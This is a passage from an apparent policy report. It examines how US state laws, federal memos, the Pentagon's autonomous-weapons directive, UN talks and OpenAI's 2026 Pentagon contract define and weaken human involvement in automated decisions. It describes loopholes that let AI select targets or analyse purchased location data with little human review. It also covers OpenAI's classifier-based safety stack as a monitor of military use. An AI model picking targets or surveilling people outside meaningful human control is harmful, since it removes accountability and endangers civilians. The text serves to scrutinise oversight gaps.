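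The company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the company will be the first to judge what is reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

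One exclusion also brings back a kind of human-involvement exemption. The law does not cover a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for a person to review. But a program that reduces a ten-page application to five lines and leaves out the applicant's best qualification may decide the outcome as surely as a low score would. A similar exclusion elsewhere in the statute applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision, but the exclusion for summarizing and similar tools has no such condition.

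### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency moved towards a wider exemption, and its final rules covered far fewer systems than its early drafts. In its March 2024 draft, the agency proposed a right to opt out of automated decision-making technology, and risk assessments for uses such as significant decisions and extensive profiling (CPPA, 2024). Businesses objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency was exceeding its powers and that the opt-out could lawfully cover only significant decisions "made without human involvement".

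The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, and the final rules use almost the same phrase. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the rules as covering technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the rules don't cover technology that merely facilitates a human decision. CalChamber got much of what it asked for, but it was one of many critics, so its letter may not have caused the change. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint, a privacy software company.

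To count as human involvement, the reviewer must do or have all of the following:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The second condition makes California's test strict because the reviewer must actually do the analysis. Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that an overseer be able to interpret and override a system. Someone who signed denials in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would fail California's test, whatever their training and authority.

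If the reviewer meets the test, however, these rules no longer apply to the system, and the business does not have to give notice that it used the technology or offer an opt-out. A New York employer gains much less by adding a recruiter, because the New York law still applies when a score outweighs everything else. In California, a reviewer can give the score the most weight and agree with it 99 times in 100, and the decision is still exempt if the reviewer analyses each case.

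The test also sets no minimum time for a review, and the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers qualify. If it judges too generously, the people affected get no notice and are unlikely to find out. Defendants in Section 702 cases had the same difficulty when prosecutors did not notify them.

### "A principal basis" in federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for most federal agencies' use of AI. Its 2024 memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under both OMB memos, the safeguards depend on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis"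 for a decision or action.

M-25-21 calls AI "high-impact" if it meets that test and the decision has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as someone's civil rights, health or access to housing. The agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal.

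The memo doesn't exempt AI merely because a human takes part, since AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The wording "a principal basis" also makes an exemption harder to claim, because a decision can have more than one. But the memo never defines the phrase. Suppose an immigration agency's software estimates how likely someone is to miss a court hearing, and an officer reads the estimate and the person's file before deciding on detention. The agency could call the estimate a principal basis or just one of many considerations. Finding out which description was accurate would require comparing the estimates with the officers' decisions.

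For some purposes the memo presumes that AI is high-impact. An official who disagrees about a particular system must give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary. But the presumption covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency that considers its software merely advisory could argue that the presumption never applied, so it had nothing to publish. The text allows that reading, though it is a poor one, because the written reasons ought to address whether the software is merely advisory.

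Agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to. An inventory lets outsiders see that a system exists and ask why the agency did not class it as high-impact. New York's law has no comparable requirement, so an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to disclose that decision. Still, an inventory entry records the agency's conclusion about a system, not how closely its staff follow the system's output.

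The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Limited pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. The Federation of American Scientists describes the 2025 approach as more flexible and agency-driven than the earlier one. Even under the 2024 memo, the consequences of breaking the rules were uncertain. When a commenter proposed making agencies' funding depend on compliance, OMB (2024) declined to commit itself in advance.

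### One applicant under four tests

Suppose software scores a job applicant, and a recruiter analyses the score together with the résumé and an interview. The recruiter is free to disregard the score, but the applicant narrowly misses out because it is low. Whether the rules cover the software depends on which test they use and, under two of the tests, on how much weight the recruiter gives each factor.

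| Rule | Score counts 40%, the others 30% each | All three count equally |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered | Covered |
| California, from 2027 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Federal memo, if the employer is an agency | Probably covered | Arguable |

A low score harms the applicant equally under each rule. Colorado's test comes closest to tracking that harm because it depends on whether the score influenced the decision, not on how the employer arranged the process.

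### The case for a threshold

Some threshold is necessary because Local Law 144 refers to any computational process derived from "data analytics", which could describe a spreadsheet that averages interview marks. If every such file needed an independent audit, employers would spend a lot of money for little benefit, and applicants would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them. In comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and needed data analytics to process them. It objected that waiting ten business days after giving notice would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter asked the city to drop "data analytics" from the law.

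Legislators can exempt spreadsheets without exempting every system that involves a person. New York's final rule covers only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their importance, so it does not cover a formula with weights that a manager typed in. Colorado excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning, and it separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" of any technology. California's approach is more circular. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the state excludes spreadsheets and calculators only if they do not replace human decision-making.

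A better argument for California's exemption is that it gives businesses a reason to pay for real reviews. If a company owed the same notices whether or not anyone read the file, it might save money by dropping the reviewer. The incentive works only if someone can tell a real review from a token one, and the rules mostly leave that judgment to the business. The argument also assumes that a human reviewer makes the decision fairer. One New York commenter disputed this, describing a recruiter who scans a résumé for ten seconds, decides on instinct and records no reason, and Local Law 144 requires no bias audit of such a recruiter.

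Excluding simple technology also creates a problem. M-25-21 does not treat a system as AI if its behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules", so Cigna's PxDx system for denying insurance claims might well not count as AI.

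## Human judgment and control in weapons policy

The Pentagon wrote its rule on human involvement in weapons years before the city and state laws on automated decisions. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013 Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, proposed a rival standard, "meaningful human control". Governments have argued over the two phrases ever since without agreeing on what either means.

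### Judgment and control

Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over each attack. In a 2016 paper for the group, Richard Moyes wrote that the phrase rested on two ideas he thought most people shared. Machines should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The group was therefore considering token involvement early on. Moyes thought that control also required predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time for a person to think and step in. He set no minimum for any of these, and the group expected governments to negotiate the details.

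A requirement for human "judgment" is easier to satisfy than one for human "control". Suppose a commander studies an area, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there, and releases a drone that picks its own target an hour later. The commander has exercised judgment, but it is much less clear that anyone controlled the attack, because the drone chose what to hit and nobody checked whether a civilian lorry had arrived in the meantime.

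### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the military to test weapons under realistic conditions, review their legality and train the people who use them. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive does not ban any weapon, and it never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

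The directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, takes the phrase to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. The directive's text is weaker. It calls for clear procedures to switch functions on and off and for the ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways, but its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator cannot override after launch, and it does not prohibit them.

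The strictest part of the directive is a senior review. Before the military formally develops certain autonomous weapons, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them. Before troops receive the weapons, three officials must approve them again, including an under secretary who was not part of the first review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define.

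The directive applies only to a "weapon system". It does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program like Lavender, which marked targets but did not fire at them, might therefore fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

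### Three kinds of weapon

Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends mostly on its category.

| Category | What happens once the weapon is active | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator | Required, with an exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | It can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop it | Required, unless it attacks only equipment, such as incoming missiles, in specified kinds of defence |
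| Semi-autonomous | It is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Not required |

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with having a human on the loop. The match is imperfect because the directive counts a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous even if it locks on to its target after launch, when the operator may no longer be able to intervene.

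The definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets alone, but semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons could meet both tests. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The only difference between such a weapon and a fully autonomous one may be a setting or a standing order.

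The Pentagon has to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from the review, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon in a way that would have required the review. These are useful safeguards, but the department does not have to publish the decisions. Only department representatives sit on a working group that advises on whether a weapon needs the review.

### When the tanks scatter

The category is hardest to determine when a target changes after the operator selects it. The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and not a general class, such as a particular model of tank.

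In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected.

The Pentagon could argue that the tanks still count as selected targets after they separate, because they are the same tanks the operator chose. Its directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify, track and prioritise targets. It also allows homing missiles, as long as the crew's tactics maximise the chance that the missile will find only the selected targets.

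But the drones must now determine which tanks belonged to the formation. If they tracked each tank from the moment the operator selected it, the Pentagon's argument holds. If they can recognise only a tank's model, they are searching for a class of target and might destroy a tank from another unit that nobody had considered. The weapon is then choosing its own targets and should count as autonomous.

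The rule that the drones must stop or get further input might not help. The commander may have allowed them an hour and an area of ten square kilometres, and the scattered tanks could still be inside that area. Enemy jamming could also prevent the drones from contacting anyone.

The Pentagon normally categorizes a weapon by its intended use before developing it. If planners describe a swarm as a weapon for attacking formations that an operator has selected, it needs no senior review, so senior officials never have to consider what it does when a formation breaks up.

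### The argument for a flexible standard

The United States has left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, American diplomats said that the right level of human judgment depends on where and how the military uses the weapon. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop several incoming missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, some missiles would get through. A drone searching a city for a vehicle has more time and many more civilians around it.

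According to the Lieber Institute, American diplomats also argue that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions. The diplomats say that fixed standards would hold back American forces while their enemies ignored the rules, and that commanders and operators remain accountable for an attack whatever the machine did.

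The Lieber Institute paper accepts that flexibility has real military benefits but doubts it would survive a long war. It cites the hurried checks that Israeli officers reportedly made of Lavender's targets. It warns that without additions such as minimum review procedures and stricter rules for the riskiest functions, the American standard could become "more formal than substantive". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is harsher. It treats the Pentagon's rejection of the limits the AI company Anthropic wanted on military use of its models as a sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

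The American argument is a good reason to reject a single rule for every weapon, such as requiring a person to approve each shot, but a weaker reason to leave the standard undefined. The Pentagon could set different minimums for missile defence and for drones over a city, just as it already treats defensive systems differently in the senior review. The point about accountability is also weaker than it sounds. Just Security notes that if the swarm unlawfully attacks the wrong tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

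### Britain's definition

A precise definition can exclude more systems than a vague one. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction", and it kept nearly the same wording in 2017. To qualify, a machine would have to understand what its commander wanted to achieve and work out how to do it. A system that followed programmed rules counted only as "automated", however little human involvement it had.

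The ministry acknowledged that no weapon met this definition or was likely to soon. It also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. That promise ruled out almost nothing. Britain could have built the drone swarm and let it hunt tanks by itself without breaking that promise, although the Pentagon would have called it autonomous.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called Britain's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It warned that Britain was making an international definition harder to reach and recommended bringing the British one into line, but the government refused. By 2023, when another Lords committee examined AI in weapons, the ministry no longer had a working definition because it worried that a narrow one would soon be out of date. The committee urged the ministry to adopt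 one anyway, but it declined again.

Machines that reason are harder to predict than machines that follow rules, so the ministry had some basis for separating the two. But people worried about autonomous weapons mainly because machines might choose whom to attack, and a machine can do that without understanding anyone's intent.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military's use of AI. It requires the new version to fit the administration's policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep "appropriate levels of human judgment".

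The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This standard is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop, and it may be weaker than either. An officer who reviews an attack afterwards and adjusts the software before the next one has arguably taken corrective action. If the revised directive relied on this definition, the Pentagon could call a weapon controllable even when nobody could have stopped the attack.

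The administration had not published a revised directive by late September, according to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on The Washington Post. None appears to have come out since. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

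NSPM-11 also cancelled President Joe Biden's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance apparently includes a 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Senate's defence bill

Congress may put some of these rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, so a later administration could not drop it just by rewriting the directive. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

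The draft repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions that an inspector could check. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The records could matter most, because they would let investigators find out, after the drones attacked the scattered tanks, whether they had followed the original formation or fired at anything of the right model. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. Its testing office would check that the weapons worked as expected, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

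The supervision requirement goes further than the directive, but its wording leaves unclear whether a drone must be supervised in flight or only designed to allow supervision. If the design is enough, a drone might comply while flying unsupervised because the enemy has jammed the signal from its operator.

The draft flatly prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Nobody could get around this by calling a level of human judgment "appropriate". But because the ban applies to a "decision", it would not clearly cover software that warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a response when the president has only a few minutes to choose. Biden's framework was broader because it also protected the human role in informing the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons,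 but the committee left it out.

Congress had not enacted the defence bill by early December 2026, so negotiators could still change or remove these provisions.

### The UN's compromise wording

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

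The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) combined the two rival standards, stating that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to make sure that attacks complied with international law. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists this phrase as one of the two subjects that received the most attention in 2025.

"Context-appropriate" is as open-ended as the Pentagon's "appropriate", but the draft also listed ways to provide the judgment and control. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and make sure that it can be deactivated in time or can destroy or disable itself. An inspector could check most of these measures. However, the draft used "should"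 for them, so a state could accept the principle without taking the measures.

The phrase's position in the draft also mattered. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair had moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. States that saw no need for new rules could more easily treat it as optional there.

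In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that many delegations considered this too weak. The American wording would have been very hard to enforce, because an investigator would have to prove what an operator was thinking to show a lack of good faith, rather than find out whether the operator was able to stop the weapon.

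### The September text

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, asked them to keep the existing elements and recommended that any future treaty ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. American and Russian diplomats instead cut the text back in the final 15 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Yu (2026) in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*.

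The two countries removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and another that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. 谭 recounts that this happened in a closed meeting, after the UN had turned off its cameras and outside observers had left. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Some of the deleted provisions, which American diplomats resisted as international commitments, resembled rules already in the Pentagon's own directive.

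The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. At that meeting, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the report still required control and human judgment. Austria complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes, which would let every military write its own working definition.

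One part of the outcome is stricter than the Pentagon's approach. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that a weapon falls within the group's description if it "is capable of" selecting and attacking targets without a person. Its purpose and main function do not matter, and the group had rejected proposals based on them. The description would therefore cover a drone that could select and attack targets on its own, even if its owner always kept an operator in charge. It would also cover many weapons that Britain used to call automated.

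The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the description if people have themselves identified the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the weapon selects which members to attack, the description covers it. This distinction resembles the Pentagon's and leaves the same uncertainty about a formation that scatters.

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. Its point about constant control is reasonable, since even supporters of meaningful human control do not generally expect a person to steer a missile all the way to its target. Its point about legal standards would leave the references with little effect beyond existing law.

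### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty. Over the last two days, the majority gave up one term after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and then "an instrument".

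At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

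Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A group of states did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in a separate treaty after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. A similar treaty could define human control without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined the landmine ban.

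## Human-control and surveillance clauses in the Pentagon's AI contracts

On 27 February 2026, after a few days of talks, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Pentagon agreed on a contract for using OpenAI's models on the military's classified networks. The contract includes the phrase "human control", which diplomats have argued over for more than a decade. OpenAI published several clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, but the full contract is still secret. Most of the limits in the published clauses depend on rules that the Pentagon writes or interprets itself.

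### "Any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of AI. Anthropic's terms for national security work barred the government from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

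On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, Arms Control Today reported. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) explains in the Lawfare article *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the department had 180 days to put this wording into its AI contracts. In his memo, Hegseth also asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic's bans were such constraints because they covered uses that the law allows. No American law prohibits autonomous weapons, and agencies may buy large amounts of data about Americans.

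Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. The Pentagon reportedly offered to respect the company's limits "as appropriate", according to EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon then agreed to drop "as appropriate", but that the talks still failed because the department wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

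The Pentagon argued that a private company should not dictate how the military operates. This is a serious argument because voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a supplier that switched off its model during an operation could endanger troops. Even EFF, which opposes the OpenAI deal, thinks companies should not have so much power over people's privacy. But a ban that both sides sign in advance is different from a veto over each operation. Amodei was also not asking for a permanent ban on autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

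In August a federal judge overturned one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld another by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

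### The weapons clause

OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its AI "for all lawful purposes". It bars the Pentagon from using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". To know what this forbids, a reader has to find a rule that requires human control.

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not control. If a drone has passed the directive's reviews and its commander used appropriate judgment before releasing it, the directive does not require anyone to control which target it picks. On a literal reading, the contract would then let OpenAI's model choose the target. Narrower or classified policies may require control in particular cases, but the published text does not name any.

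OpenAI could answer that "control" was a loose word for the judgment the directive requires. Courts generally try to avoid reading a contract term as pointless, so a judge might agree. The clause would then have some effect, but the Pentagon would breach it only if it violated its own policy.

The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If the model picks a target and an officer approves it after a few seconds, the Pentagon can say the model did not direct the weapon independently. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, raises this problem and cites the brief checks Israeli officers reportedly made of targets picked by Lavender. The published clause sets no standard for the officer's review.

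The same sentence bars the AI from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" for which existing rules require a person's approval. It doesn't create any new approval requirements, so if the Pentagon drops one from its policy, and no law or regulation requires the approval, the AI can make the decision. OpenAI describes its position more broadly, as a "red line" against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

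President Trump's June order to revise the directive makes this a practical concern. If the contract follows whatever policy is in force, a new directive that required only "corrective action" after an attack would weaken the contract without OpenAI signing anything. The link could also help OpenAI, because the ban might grow stricter in the same way if Congress passes the Senate committee's requirement that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons.

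The policy may have been uncertain even when OpenAI signed. Human Rights Watch says Hegseth's January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But the directive was still in place for Trump to revise in June.

### The surveillance clauses

The February text requires the Pentagon's intelligence activities to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules, which the Pentagon already had to obey. The text also bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" but doesn't define "unconstrained". EFF asks what the word means "and according to whom".

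In the literal sense, monitoring is constrained if any rule limits it. Even the NSA's bulk phone records programme would have counted as constrained, because analysts needed a reason to search the records. Laperruque points out that the laws named in the contract have rarely prevented surveillance on that scale.

The February clause left another gap, for purchased data. Suppose an Army unit buys a file of phone locations and asks OpenAI's model which phones at a protest in Columbus later travelled to Washington. The Ohio woman's phone is one of them. Anyone can buy the file, so the Pentagon could argue that it was not "private information" and that the clause did not apply.

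Critics quickly noticed the gap. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and many people uninstalled ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* reports that he asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract.

On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the AI for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including through buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is an improvement because it names purchased data and covers both buying and using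 it, so the Army unit would now have to argue about what it was doing with the file.

Tillipman says that "consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the agreement's ban on domestic surveillance or limit it. She thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what the law allows. Under that reading, the clause bans only surveillance that is already illegal, and the government considers a good deal of domestic surveillance legal.

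The unit could also say it was looking for foreign agents at the protest and picked up the Ohio woman's movements incidentally. Neither "intentionally" nor "deliberate" clearly rules this out. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were Americans, the military obtained data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results.

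However, a judge who followed Judge Bates could well find that the Army unit acted intentionally. Bates counted the NSA's collection of domestic messages as intentional because the agency knew it would happen. The NSA escaped the statute's ban because of further wording, which OpenAI's clause lacks. But the FISC was already supervising the NSA's programme, and nothing published gives a judge a similar role under OpenAI's contract.

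Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, made three further criticisms:

- "Surveillance" could have the narrow meaning it has in the 1978 act, which does not include analysing commercial data.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" could require watching someone over time. A single question, such as who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York, might not count.
- The second sentence records what the department "understands", when it could simply have stated what the contract prohibits.

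The first objection is important because, as Laperruque explains, the government has long held that searching data it already has is not surveillance. But the clause mentions the "use" of purchased data, and that word would add very little if only collection counted. Carson's second point is stronger for "monitoring" than for "tracking", since most people would say that working out where someone has been from their phone's location is tracking them. The third is the weakest, because a signed statement of what one side understands is good evidence of what a term means, though plainer wording would have avoided the argument.

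OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. It published no contract wording for this promise, and Carson doubted that any existed. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful, given those agencies' history, but asks whether they could have another part of the Pentagon run searches for them. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, says that excluding intelligence work "doesn't solve the problem", because ordinary military units can analyse bought data too. The exclusion would not protect the Ohio woman in the example, because the Army unit is not an intelligence agency.

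### Rules "as they exist today"

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". If the Pentagon later relaxed its policy, it would still have to follow the old one when using OpenAI's models.

The published clauses do not clearly support this. They give a date only for Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence that bans using AI to independently direct weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years 1947 and 1978 in the surveillance clauses are parts of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. Jain told Nolan that "nothing in what they've released" would stop the policies from changing.

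The rest of the contract may contain a term that fixes the rules as of February. Such a term would prevent a later, weaker directive from loosening the contract. But it would also preserve the gap in the 2023 directive, which already requires judgment instead of control. It also would not stop Pentagon lawyers from reinterpreting a law that had not changed, as Tillipman notes.

### Cloud-only deployment

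OpenAI also replies that its models run only in data centres, not on "edge devices" such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so the military could not use OpenAI's models to power one.

This rules out one important case, a drone that loses its connection and has to rely on an OpenAI model to keep hunting, but OpenAI's models could still be involved in the decisions that lead to an attack. Transformer explains that a drone can use a small onboard program to recognise what it sees while larger models in a data centre handle the other tasks. A model in the cloud could rank the targets and assign one to each drone, and the drones could then attack without a person checking the list.

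The reply does not work for surveillance, because an agency would probably analyse millions of location records in a data centre anyway. OpenAI seems to recognise this. It cites cloud-only deployment as a reason the military cannot use its models for autonomous weapons, but not as a reason the military cannot use them for mass surveillance.

### The company's own safeguards

Third, OpenAI replies that it can detect and block forbidden uses itself. It keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the software that filters and monitors what its models do. The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag particular kinds of requests. OpenAI says the stack will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

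Tillipman thinks this may be the best protection in the deal, because software can block a request before any harm occurs, while a contract claim comes afterwards. But she asks what happens if the software blocks something lawful. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and in his memo Hegseth treats suppliers' restrictions as obstacles. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

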